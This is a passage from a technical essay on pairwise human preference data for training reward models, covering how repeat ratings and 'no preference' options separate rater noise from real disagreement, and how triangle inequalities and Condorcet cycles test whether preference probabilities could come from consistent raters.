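produces exactly the same distribution of labels.

A rater who gives no answer on a share a(z) of occasions can lean at most 1 − a(z) in either direction, so |m(z)| ≤ 1 − a(z). Averaging this over raters gives the first limit. Because m(z) lies between −1 and 1, its square is at most |m(z)|, so the average of m(Z)² is at most 1 − α. That average equals μ² + τ, which gives the second limit, on τ.

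Every point within the limits is also possible. τ is 0 if all raters are alike, and it reaches its upper limit if each rater always picks y, always picks y' or never has an answer. Mixing these two kinds of population gives every value in between.

At P = 0.7, α can therefore be anything from 0 to 0.6, and τ can be anything from 0 to 0.84 − α. The populations in the table lie at three of the four corners of this region.

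A larger dataset doesn't help. Wavering and split populations produce the same labels with the same probabilities. Any rule that uses these labels to classify a population as one or the other will therefore have two error rates that add up to 1. For example, a rule that correctly classifies 90% of split populations will also misclassify 90% of wavering populations as split. A perfectly trained preference model can't distinguish them either, because it would output 0.70 for all three populations.

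### Asking the same person twice

We can estimate τ by asking people the same question more than once, because people who waver change their answers more often than people with firm views.

Two answers coded as +1 or −1 have a product of +1 if they match and −1 if they differ. The chance that they differ is therefore

(1 − average product)/2.

If the answers come from two different raters, they are independent and each has an average of μ, so the average product is μ². If they come from the same rater z, asked twice, the average product for that rater is m(z)², and averaging over raters gives μ² + τ. Subtracting one rate from the other,

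(different raters disagree) − (same rater disagrees) = (1 − μ²)/2 − (1 − μ² − τ)/2 = τ/2.

In the table, the gaps are 0, 0.42 and 0.12, which are half of 0, 0.84 and 0.24.

Repeats alone can't reveal α. Suppose we replace the 60% who toss a coin with people who really do prefer y on some days and y' on others, equally often. They would never press a "no preference" button, so α would be 0, but τ and both disagreement rates would stay the same. Offering the button distinguishes this wavering population from the coin-tossing one, but not from the split one, because nobody in the wavering or split population would press it. In general, developers need both repeats and the button.

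### From the answers to a decision

Saravanan and colleagues propose collecting ordinary labels as usual and adding the other two kinds on a smaller set. For a given pair, the steps are:

1. Collect one forced choice from each of n_B raters. The average answer estimates μ.
2. Ask n_R other raters to judge the pair twice. The average product of the two answers estimates μ² + τ, and subtracting the square of the estimate from step 1 leaves an estimate of τ.
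3. Let n_A further raters decline to choose. The share who do so estimates α.
4. If α is above a chosen threshold, ask again or abstain. Otherwise, if τ is above its own threshold, personalise. If both are low, treat the disagreement as noise and average it out.

α comes first in step 4 because a developer who finds that many people have no answer should learn why before deciding what the other answers mean. Saravanan and colleagues set both thresholds at 0.15 in their simulations. With those thresholds, the developer would average in the wavering population, personalise in the split one and ask again in the undecided one. The value of 0.15 has no special status, and a developer who finds personalising expensive could reasonably set the threshold for τ higher.

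The estimate of τ in step 2 is too low on average, by (1 − μ²)/n_B. Random error makes the square of an estimated average larger than the true square, and step 2 subtracts that square. With only four ordinary labels at P = 0.7, the bias is 0.84/4 = 0.21, so the estimate for the undecided population would average 0.03 instead of 0.24. A developer could easily mistake its coin-tossers and firm supporters for people who all waver alike. The correction is to replace the squared estimate μ̂² with

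(n_B · μ̂² − 1)/(n_B − 1).

This equals the average product over all pairs of different raters, so the corrected method compares how often raters agree with themselves to how often they agree with each other.

The required samples are large. To choose the right action for all of Q pairs with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

n_R ≥ (32/Γ²) · log(6Q/δ), n_B ≥ (128/Γ²) · log(6Q/δ), n_A ≥ (2/Γ²) · log(6Q/δ),

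where Γ is the smallest distance between any true value of τ or α and its threshold. For one pair, with Γ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, this means 3,830 repeats, 15,320 ordinary labels and 240 labels with the option to decline.

These are worst-case guarantees, and a developer can learn a lot from less data. With 100 repeats and plenty of ordinary labels, the standard error of τ is about 0.1 in the wavering population. That is small enough to distinguish this population easily from the split one, but only barely from the undecided one.

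Few developers will ask 100 people the same question twice, but they can pool data from many pairs, because the gap between the two average disagreement rates is still half the average τ. With 1,000 pairs, each judged twice by one rater and once by another, the standard error of the average τ is below 0.05. This average would measure how much of the disagreement in a dataset is persistent, but not which pairs it comes from.

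The evidence that the procedure works comes entirely from synthetic data. Saravanan and colleagues generated labels from their own model, with 512 ordinary labels per pair and between 2 and 64 of each of the other two kinds. Ordinary labels alone led to the right action about as often as guessing, and only the combination of all three kinds identified all three actions reliably. Because the labels came from the model, these results confirm the algebra but don't test whether people behave as the model assumes.

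### When repeats mislead

The derivation assumes that a rater's two answers are independent once we know who the rater is. Memory can break this assumption, as it can in a swap test. Suppose everyone in the wavering population remembers and repeats their first answer half the time. Raters then contradict themselves 21% of the time instead of 42%, and the estimate of τ rises from 0 to 0.42, which would lead a developer to personalise for differences in taste that don't exist.

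A longer delay reduces the effect of memory but gives raters time to change their minds. If one in ten people in the split population has switched sides by the second session, in equal numbers each way, the estimate falls from 0.84 to 0.64. Comparing results after a day with results after a few weeks would give some idea of the size of both effects.

**Presentation order** also affects the estimate of τ. If coming first adds 0.1 to a response's chance of winning, as in the earlier inflation example, repeating the pair in the same order raises the estimate by 0.04, because the order favors the same response both times. Reversing the order lowers it by 0.04. Drawing a new random order each time leaves it unchanged, so it is the best design.

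Undecided raters may also share a habit instead of tossing fair coins. Suppose 30% of people prefer y, 30% prefer y', and the 40% with no preference always pick the longer response, which is y. Then y wins 70% of the time, nobody changes their answer, and the population looks exactly like the split one even though its real preferences are evenly balanced. Saravanan and colleagues show that if we don't know how undecided raters choose, forced choices don't even determine μ. Another reason to offer the "no preference" button is that it would expose this habit.

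Even an accurate τ includes every stable difference between raters, whether they differ in values or merely understood the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. If both answer consistently, a repeat test will count them as persistently disagreeing. Clearer instructions could remove that disagreement, so a developer should ask a few raters how they understood the question before building a personalised model.

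### How often raters disagree, and about what

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined individual votes in two datasets used to train reward models. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five raters each, including the pairs its creators had removed because raters disagreed too much. A pair counted as diverging if raters preferred different responses, unless every rater either called it a tie or had only a slight preference. By this definition, preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

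The researchers then read samples of these pairs and listed why raters might have disagreed. A pair could have more than one cause.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
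| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |

For instance, someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. Another prompt told the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described such a server, while the other was written as if it came from one.

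Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual tastes rather than mistakes, which is plausible, but their data don't establish it. No rater judged the same pair twice, and the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts, agreeing with one another only moderately (κ of 0.59 and 0.58). A difference in length may explain why a choice was hard, but it doesn't show that any rater consistently prefers short answers.

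The rate of disagreement doesn't settle the question either. If every rater independently picked the better response 88% of the time, four raters would split on 40% of pairs, almost the same share as in MultiPref. Stronger evidence of real disagreement comes from pairs where some raters thought one response was significantly better and others thought the other was, because these are harder to explain as mistakes. They made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2.

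A reward model's scores aren't enough to tell inconsistent raters from raters who disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's combined scores, which run from 1 to 5. The scores it predicted for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on the better response and 1.34 points when they had strong, opposing preferences. A developer who saw only the predicted scores would have little reason to suspect that the raters disagreed.

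Kraus and Kroll suggest deciding from the type of task whether disagreement is noise. If people count how often a name appears in a document, any disagreement is an error. If they judge whether a remark is sexist, they draw on their own beliefs, so disagreement carries information. This is a sensible way to choose where to collect repeat ratings, but it can't replace them. Kraus and Kroll acknowledge that even subjective tasks produce some careless answers.

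### How often raters disagree with themselves

Studies rarely ask the same person to judge the same pair of chatbot responses twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small set of such repeats. Participants judged pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, where one answer drew on stored personal information and the other didn't. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called a response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

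A rater who picks a favourite 80% of the time would match their own earlier answer 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Four such raters would be split on 59% of pairs even if they all had the same favourite, well above the 39% in MultiPref. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different pairs and counted ties differently, but it shows that inconsistency alone could produce a lot of disagreement.

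The result also limits how large τ could be. Two different raters with average answer μ disagree at most half the time. If one rater's answers differ 32% of the time, τ can't exceed 2 × (0.50 − 0.32) = 0.36. We can't estimate τ from this study, because the participants judged answers to their own questions and no two saw the same pair. The 32% also includes people who moved to "about the same", and it comes from only ten people, so it may be too high for other raters.

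In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) collected far more repeats on a different subject. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each of the five sessions had 60 comparisons, and the same six appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their characteristics randomised. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their own usual choice about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Two answers picked at random from the same person to the same comparison would therefore differ at most about 11% to 32% of the time.

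People were most consistent when nearly all the characteristics favoured one patient, and less consistent when different characteristics favoured different patients. This fits the gap between "much better" and "slightly better" in the chatbot study. The figures may understate inconsistency among ordinary raters, because the analysis kept only those of the 1,410 initial participants who came back and passed every attention check.

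Keswani and colleagues also tested whether raters stay the same over time. They fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session and found that the models agreed less when the sessions were further apart. Some people came to rely on fewer characteristics, while others varied with no clear pattern. So the assumption that a rater has one fixed m(z) fails for at least some people within two weeks. An earlier, smaller study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), used a similar design with up to ten sessions.

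Raters' consistency depends on what they judge. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some of the same pairs again in reverse order. They gave the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases, and the other eight ratings moved by one point each. People may well be more consistent when describing two responses than when choosing between them, but 24 repeat ratings are too few to estimate how much more.

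Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in existing data. In PRISM, they found 683 cases where the same person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of them (20%). They also report that the median person was inconsistent in 56% of their own cases. Both figures can be right only if cases are spread very unevenly across people, or if the median leaves out people with no inconsistencies. The 20% is therefore the safer estimate of how often scores changed.

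These are scores for single responses, so they don't directly measure how often a choice between two responses would change. Someone who gives 80 and 70 on one day and 60 and 50 on the next has changed both scores by 20 points but still prefers the same response. But a change of only five points can reverse a close choice.

### Whether there is a preference to report

A repeat test measures how stable answers are, but not why some change. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish two possible explanations. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no view and responds only because the task requires it. A *constructed preference* is one a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so it can change when different considerations come to mind.

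In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people were asked the same survey questions at different times, their answers on several political issues were only weakly correlated, which suggested that many had no opinion to report. Psychologists later showed that people may choose one option yet rate the rejected one higher, and that describing a treatment by its survival rate rather than its death rate can change their choice.

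In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person gave an identical response to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Four appeared to be mistakes in doing the task, and one seemed to be a real but unsettled opinion. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

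The 44 cases contain only large changes, so the 57% figure for non-attitudes can't be applied to all ratings. The researchers also relied heavily on the topic when classifying the cases. They counted every inconsistency about generic content as a non-attitude, on the grounds that nobody has a real preference about a greeting. But a rater who had just seen a much warmer greeting might have a real preference.

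When a person picks y in 75% of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues accept 0.75 as a weak preference if the preference is constructed, meaning that the variation shows how the person weighs real considerations. They reject that reading if the person has no view or if the answers follow the wording of the question. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, one person rated a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and a reworded request with the same meaning 0. Averaging many such ratings would measure the effect of the wording more precisely without removing it.

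As with forced choices in general, the objection holds for forecasts but is weaker when the aim is to serve people better. In the repeat test, a person with no view and a person torn between two good reasons both have m = 0, but only the second would benefit from an answer that addressed both reasons. A "no preference" button helps separate them if people are willing to use it. Survey researchers have found that many people answer questions they have no opinion on to be cooperative, and that adding a "don't know" option changes the results dramatically. An estimate of α therefore depends on how visible and acceptable the button is.

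Inconsistency may also push results in one direction. Excluding the most inconsistent raters in PluriHarms raised the average harm rating. Ghafouri and colleagues report a strong negative correlation (−0.65) between a person's inconsistency and their average rating, and argue that unstable raters are more permissive. The scale could explain part of this correlation, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Neither demographic nor psychological characteristics predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers can't avoid the problem by screening people in advance.

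Some evidence points to stable differences between people. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four people who judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each judgment. A classifier that saw one judgment and its explanation identified the person 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With 50 judgments averaged, it was right 96% of the time. The classifier could use each person's writing style as well as their opinions, so its accuracy doesn't measure persistent disagreement about the answers. But it shows that habits that are hard to detect in one answer can be clear across many, so developers may learn more about a rater by asking varied questions than by asking the same question twice.

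A changed answer can also be an improvement. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), several people who had to explain their reasons changed their minds about which facts should affect who gets a kidney. Two of them reconsidered whether it matters that a patient has dependents. This would count as inconsistency in a repeat test, although the later answer is arguably the better guide to what the person values. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one or neither, and argue that it depends on why the person changed. Choices alone rarely reveal the reason, so it would be worth asking raters for one whenever they reverse a strong preference.

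Finally, the answer may depend on how the rater feels at the time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who work under sustained stress might come to favour different responses, for example ones that offer immediate comfort. They write the recorded probability as an average over states s:

P(y ≻ y' | x) = E_s [ P_s(y ≻ y' | x) ].

If raters' good and bad days balance out, collecting more labels removes their effect. But if working conditions keep most raters in the same state for months, more labels only give a more precise estimate of what stressed people prefer. This is still a hypothesis, though there is a plan to test it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, with less about people who compare chatbot responses.

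Repeats would be a poor way to detect such an effect. Suppose everyone picks the comforting response 60% of the time when rested and 80% when stressed, and half of the labels come from stressed raters. The recorded probability is then 0.70, ten points higher than for rested raters. But the rater's state adds only 0.04 to τ if both answers come from the same session, and nothing if they come from unrelated sessions. It is far easier to compare the preference probability between conditions, for instance by assigning the same pairs at random to the first and last hour of a shift.

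## Testing whether the probabilities could come from consistent raters

A consistent rater has a strict ranking of all the responses to a prompt and always picks the higher of any two. This makes the rater's preferences transitive, so a rater who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. With three or more responses, we can check whether the preference probabilities for the different pairs could all come from a population of consistent raters. Only some of the tables of probabilities that satisfy antisymmetry can come from such a population.

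### A cycle from three consistent raters

Munos and colleagues give an example in which three equally likely raters score three responses.

| Rater | Score of y₁ | Score of y₂ | Score of y₃ | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 2 | 1 | 3 | y₃, y₁, y₂ |
| z₂ | 4 | 6 | 5 | y₂, y₃, y₁ |
| z₃ | 9 | 8 | 7 | y₁, y₂, y₃ |

Raters z₁ and z₃ prefer y₁ to y₂, raters z₂ and z₃ prefer y₂ to y₃, and raters z₁ and z₂ prefer y₃ to y₁. Therefore

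P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = P(y₂ ≻ y₃) = P(y₃ ≻ y₁) = 2/3.

This is a Condorcet cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Each rater is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle because each majority consists of a different pair of raters. No reward model can reproduce this, since y₁ would need a higher score than y₂, y₂ a higher score than y₃, and y₃ a higher score than y₁.

The three rankings don't have to be equally common to produce a cycle. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) works out the probabilities for any mixture of the three and finds a cycle whenever each ranking belongs to less than half of the population. For example, if 40% of people rank the responses abc, 35% bca and 25% cab, then a beats b with probability 0.65, b beats c with 0.75, and c beats a with 0.60.

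One person can produce the same pattern. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes an academic advisor who meets a student three times a week and always picks the meeting place closer to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building each day, so her ranking of three meeting places changes from day to day, though each day's ranking is transitive. Over many weeks she picks the alumni center over the library two times in three, the library over the coffee shop two times in three, and the coffee shop over the alumni center two times in three.

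Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that scores can agree with the majority on every pair if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. If no pair is tied, it is enough to check groups of three. Suppose a longer cycle starts with a, b, c, meaning that a majority prefers a to b and a majority prefers b to c. If a majority also prefers c to a, these three form a cycle. Otherwise a majority prefers a to c, so leaving out b gives a shorter cycle, and we can repeat the step until we find a cycle of three.

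### How strong a cycle can be

Consider the three statements a ≻ b, b ≻ c and c ≻ a. A strict ranking can't satisfy all three, because that would be a cycle. It can't violate all three either, because that would be a cycle in the other direction. The rankings abc, bca and cab satisfy two of the statements, and the rankings acb, bac and cba satisfy one. Averaging over a population of consistent raters gives

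1 ≤ P(a ≻ b) + P(b ≻ c) + P(c ≻ a) ≤ 2.

These limits are called the triangle inequalities. The sum minus 1 is the share of people with one of the first three rankings. In the example of Munos and colleagues, the sum is 2, the maximum, so a cycle with equal links can't be stronger than theirs.

The antisymmetric cycle from earlier has 0.9 on every link, so its sum is 2.7. No population of consistent raters can produce it, because the sum for each consistent rater is at most 2. The sum for a rater with cyclic preferences can be 3, so if everyone has fixed preferences, at least 70% of people must have cyclic ones for the average to reach 2.7.

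Since P(c ≻ a) = 1 − P(a ≻ c), we can also write the upper limit as

P(a ≻ c) ≥ P(a ≻ b) + P(b ≻ c) − 1.

If every rater has a consistent ranking, and a beats b and b beats c with probability 0.9 each, then a must beat c with probability at least 0.8. Regenwetter and colleagues use this to show that looking for majority cycles can be misleading. One advisor in their example prefers a to b and b to c with probability 0.9 each, but a to c with probability only 0.7. This advisor has no majority cycle and so looks more rational than another who has one, but no mixture of rankings can produce these probabilities.

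Requiring consistent raters constrains the probabilities much less than the Bradley-Terry model does. If the probability of preferring a over b is 0.7, and that of preferring b over c is also 0.7, the model requires about 0.84 for a over c, while consistent raters can produce anything from 0.4 to 1.

The same reasoning works for small groups. Suppose the same four people judge all three pairs, and each preference in a cycle wins by three votes to one. That makes nine votes in the direction of the cycle, but four consistent people can cast at most eight, so at least one person must have contradicted themselves.

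### When there are more than five responses

Mathematicians call the set of all tables that consistent raters can produce the linear ordering polytope. For three responses, the antisymmetric tables form a cube, with one axis for each of the three probabilities. The triangle inequalities cut off two opposite corners, which together make up a third of the volume. The other two thirds of the tables pass the test, so passing is only weak evidence that the raters are consistent.

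For up to five responses, a table that satisfies antisymmetry and all the triangle inequalities can always come from consistent raters. For six or more, these conditions don't guarantee that it can. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) credits Dridi with proving both results in 1980.

We can see how it fails with six responses, a₁, a₂, a₃, b₁, b₂ and b₃. Suppose that everyone prefers each b to the two a's with a different number, and that all other pairs split evenly. Every group of three passes the triangle test. But nobody can prefer both a₁ to b₁ and a₂ to b₂, because the full chain would be

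a₁ ≻ b₁ ≻ a₂ ≻ b₂ ≻ a₁.

Each person can therefore have at most one of the preferences a₁ over b₁, a₂ over b₂ and a₃ over b₃. The shares of people with each preference can add up to at most 1, but in this table they add up to 1.5.

The number of extra conditions grows very quickly with the number of responses. For eight responses, a complete list would contain at least 488,602,996 inequalities, according to *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017). Checking a particular table doesn't require this list. A computer can use ordinary linear programming to look for a set of shares, one for each of the 40,320 possible rankings of eight responses, that reproduces the table.

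General preference models don't enforce any of these conditions. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a difference between two rewards to a skew-symmetric term that can represent cycles. The score for a pair only has to change sign when the responses swap places. With the two-number embeddings described earlier, three responses spaced 120 degrees apart, each about 1.6 from the origin, give a probability of 0.9 on every link of the cycle. A developer who reads such a model's outputs as shares of a population of consistent raters should check the triangle inequalities separately.

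### Other reasons a table can fail or pass

A failed test doesn't prove that any rater is inconsistent, because the derivation assumes that the same population judges every pair. Suppose a rating platform sends the first pair in the example of Munos and colleagues only to z₁ and z₃, the second only to z₂ and z₃, and the third only to z₁ and z₂. Every link then has a probability of 1 and the sum is 3, although all three raters are consistent.

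How ties are handled can also cause a failure. Suppose a third of people prefer a to b, a third prefer b to c and a third prefer c to a, and each group is undecided about the other two pairs. Counting ties as half gives 2/3 on each link, which is just within the limit, but dropping them gives 1, which is far outside it.

If raters make careless mistakes equally often on every pair, the sum moves towards 1.5, so the mistakes can hide a violation but can't create one. For example, a cycle with 0.7 on each link has a sum of 2.1, but with a 10% mistake rate the recorded sum is 1.98. If mistakes are more common on some pairs, they can create a violation. For instance, if everyone ranks a above b and b above c, but 20% make a mistake when comparing a with c, the sum is 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2.

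Inconsistent raters can also pass this test. If half the population has the cyclic preferences a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ a and the other half has the reverse cycle, each pairwise probability is 1/2 and the sum is 1.5.

### Different populations behind the same table

Even if we know that everyone is consistent, we usually can't tell from the table which rankings people have. Suppose half the population ranks three responses abc and the other half ranks them cba. Every pair then splits 50–50. Every pair would also split 50–50 if all six rankings were equally common.

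The two populations would react differently to the same chatbot. In the first, response b is everyone's second choice. In the second, b is the favourite of a third of people and the last choice of another third. A developer who wants a response that nobody strongly dislikes should choose b for the first population but has no reason to prefer it for the second.

The table has too few numbers to settle the question. For n responses, it has n(n − 1)/2 free numbers, but describing how common each ranking is takes n! − 1. That is 3 compared with 5 for three responses, and 10 compared with 119 for five. Having more raters per pair makes the table's numbers more precise but doesn't add new ones.

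Some tables at the edge of the possible range fit only one population. The cycle with 2/3 on every link can come only from equal shares of the three rankings that Munos and colleagues use, because its probabilities sum to 2, which rules out the other three rankings. Most tables lie further inside the range and fit many populations.

Asking the same person about more than one pair can help distinguish the two populations. In the first, everyone who prefers a to b also prefers b to c. In the second, only a third of them do, because a ≻ b holds in abc, acb and cab, and of these only abc has b ≻ c. Datasets that don't link each person's answers lack this information.

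### Mixing Bradley-Terry raters

The Bradley-Terry model can fail for a population even if it is exactly right for every person in it. This can happen when half the population has a clear favourite and the other half is equally likely to choose either response in any pair.

| | a over b | b over c | a over c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the population | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.988 |
| Second half of the population | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
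| Whole population | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.744 |
| Bradley-Terry prediction from the first two pairs | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.845 |

Each half follows the Bradley-Terry model. In the first half, the odds of 9 to 1 for each step multiply to 81 to 1 for a over c, a probability of 0.988. The population average for a over c is 0.744, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the first two pairs predicts 0.845. This prediction overstates agreement because the model assumes everyone shares the average preferences, while half of the population is indifferent however far apart the other half rates the responses.

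This also shows why a reward model's scores depend on which pairs a developer collects. Munos and colleagues prove that they do whenever the Bradley-Terry model can't match the preferences exactly. With data on only the first two pairs, the fitted probability of a over b is 0.70, which is correct. If the developer adds equally many comparisons of a with c, the best fit becomes 0.66 for each of the first two pairs and 0.79 for a over c. All three are wrong, and the fitted probability of a over b has dropped even though the raters' opinion of a and b is the same.

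Mixtures of raters also make models with a cyclic part harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues split the log-odds into a part that follows a ranking and a cyclic part. For the whole population in the table, the log-odds are 0.85, 0.85 and 1.07. The first two add up to more than the third, so the cyclic part is about 0.21 per pair, even though there is no majority cycle and no person has cyclic preferences. A non-zero cyclic part is therefore evidence against a single Bradley-Terry model, but only weak evidence about whether raters are transitive.

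The next table compares three tests that people sometimes confuse.

| a over b | b over c | a over c | Majority cycle? | Possible with consistent raters? | Fits one Bradley-Terry model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | yes | yes | no |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | yes | no | no |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | no | no | no |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.744 | no | yes | no |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.845 | no | yes | yes |

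### Whether people are transitive

The best-known evidence against transitivity comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky, who in 1969 had people choose between five gambles. In a version using 2007 dollars, the gambles range from a 7/24 chance of winning $28.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $22.40. Neighbouring gambles differ by only 1/24 in the chance of winning. Someone could have cyclic preferences by ignoring this small difference and choosing the larger prize between neighbours, but noticing the 4/24 difference between the first and last gambles and choosing the likelier one.

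Tversky selected eight of 18 volunteers who seemed prone to this pattern and showed them each of the ten pairs 20 times, mixed with other choices to make it harder to remember earlier answers. He counted a person as preferring one gamble over another if they chose it more than half the time, and concluded that some people's preferences were intransitive. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) explain in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* that researchers kept disputing this conclusion because his analysis did not allow for differences in people's true rankings.

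Regenwetter and colleagues object to the majority rule because a person whose ranking changes over time, like the advisor, can produce a majority cycle without ever being intransitive. They reanalysed Tversky's data with the triangle inequalities, which are a complete test for five options. Six of the eight people had choice frequencies that violated them, but only one violation was statistically significant, and a second was borderline (p = 0.05).

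The number of broken inequalities was a poor predictor of the p-value. One participant broke six of the 20 inequalities and had a p-value of 0.34, while another broke only one and had a p-value of 0.20. Several small violations can arise by chance more easily than a single large one.

They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student made 20 choices for every pair in three sets of gambles, one of which had prizes such as sandwiches and movie rentals. This gave 54 tables of choice frequencies. Eighteen of the tables fell outside the limits, but only two did so significantly, both from the same student. About that many would be significant by chance if every student's preferences were transitive.

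The test could have missed some intransitivity. In simulations with the same amount of data, it rejected 76.6% of 1,000 tables drawn at random from outside the limits. Real intransitive preferences may well lie closer to the limits than random tables do, which would make them harder to detect.

*Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) points out that this approach assumes people draw at random from a mixture of preferences each time they choose. The assumption matters because the test uses only the overall frequencies. Someone who had cyclic preferences for the first half of the experiment and the reverse cycle for the second half would choose each gamble in a pair half the time, and so would pass the test.

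A reanalysis of 107 datasets that pooled choices across people is more relevant to preference probabilities, because each frequency is the share of a group that chose one option, as in P(y ≻ y' | x). Only 12 of the datasets fell outside the limits, and four did so significantly, which is no more than chance would produce. Regenwetter and colleagues put less weight on these results because some of the studies let people change earlier answers, so the choices may not be independent.

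Overall, I'd put it no more strongly than this: consistent people whose rankings differ or change can explain most of these data.

The data come almost entirely from gambles and similar choices, though, and judgments of long texts may behave differently.

### How likely cycles are among many responses

Liu, Long and colleagues approach the question from theory. They consider m raters and n responses, with at least three of each, and prove that

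Pr(at least one Condorcet cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂ · n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The probability approaches 1 as the number of *responses* grows, and the number of raters can stay fixed. The theorem assumes that each rater independently draws a strict ranking, with all n! rankings equally likely.

The case of three raters shows why this happens. They can rank three responses in 6³ = 216 combinations, and 12 of these, or 1 in 18, produce a cycle. If we divide a larger set of responses into separate groups of three, each group has an independent 1 in 18 chance of a cycle. The probability of at least one cycle is therefore no lower than 1 − (17/18)¹⁰ ≈ 0.44 with 30 responses, and no lower than about 0.90 with 120.

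The prediction of cycles depends mostly on the assumption that all rankings are equally likely. Under that assumption, every preference probability in the full population is exactly 1/2, so the cycles come from which raters happened to be in the group, and another group would probably produce different ones. Liu, Long and colleagues defend the assumption for subjective prompts, where people's preferences may vary widely with age, gender or culture. But most sets of responses include some that nearly everyone considers worse. If more than half of a population shares one ranking, that population has no cycles, however many responses there are.

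They also simulated populations ranking three responses, varying the shares of the six possible rankings. About 6% of these populations had a cycle. The simulation covered imaginable populations, so this figure isn't an estimate of how often real raters produce cycles.

### Evidence from chatbot comparisons

*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) tested whether votes from LMArena fit the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models. Makur and Singh repeatedly split the votes at random, fitted scores to one half, and measured how far the other half departed from the predictions. The departure exceeded the threshold for a poor fit in about 10% of the splits when they included only a few language models, and in about 60% when they included 21.

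This is evidence against a single set of scores, but it doesn't prove that there are cycles. Mixing voters with different tastes, or mixing prompts, can cause the same misfit. An order effect could also contribute, because Makur and Singh kept the two presentation orders separate, while the models they tested treat them as equivalent.

The recent counts of actual cycles come from LLM judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) introduces a dataset of human preferences between long answers and reports cycle rates for the LLM judges tested on it, which range from 4.7% for GPT-4o to 15.3% for Gemini-2.5, with Llama-4 at 12.2%. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) finds cycles in 5–9% of cases where a judge compared four responses, and attributes them mainly to random error. That is plausible, since a judge with a fixed ranking would produce cycles about that often if it erred on only 2–3%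 of comparisons.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether language models' own preferences fit a model with one score per item and independent noise. For each group of three items, it measures how far the probability of i over k falls below the larger of the probabilities of i over j and j over k. This shortfall was significantly larger than noise could explain for every combination of language model and dataset (p < 0.01). However, a mixture of consistent rankings can produce such a shortfall without any cyclic preferences. For example, it can produce probabilities of 0.7 for i over j, 0.7 for j over k and 0.6 for i over k.

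None of these rates can replace a measurement on people. A human study would need many raters for all three pairs in each group of responses, and would have to allow for cycles that arise by chance. If every true probability is 1/2 and a separate, odd-numbered panel judges each pair, the majorities form a cycle 25% of the time. Even with 100 raters per pair, the sum of three estimated probabilities near 2/3 has a standard error of about 0.08, so a true sum of 2.1 would be hard to distinguish from the limit of 2. Having the same people judge all three pairs is more informative because it shows directly whether any of them chose in a cycle. Repeating the questions later would show whether they do so reliably.

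## Choosing responses with the probability, and whom the choice favours

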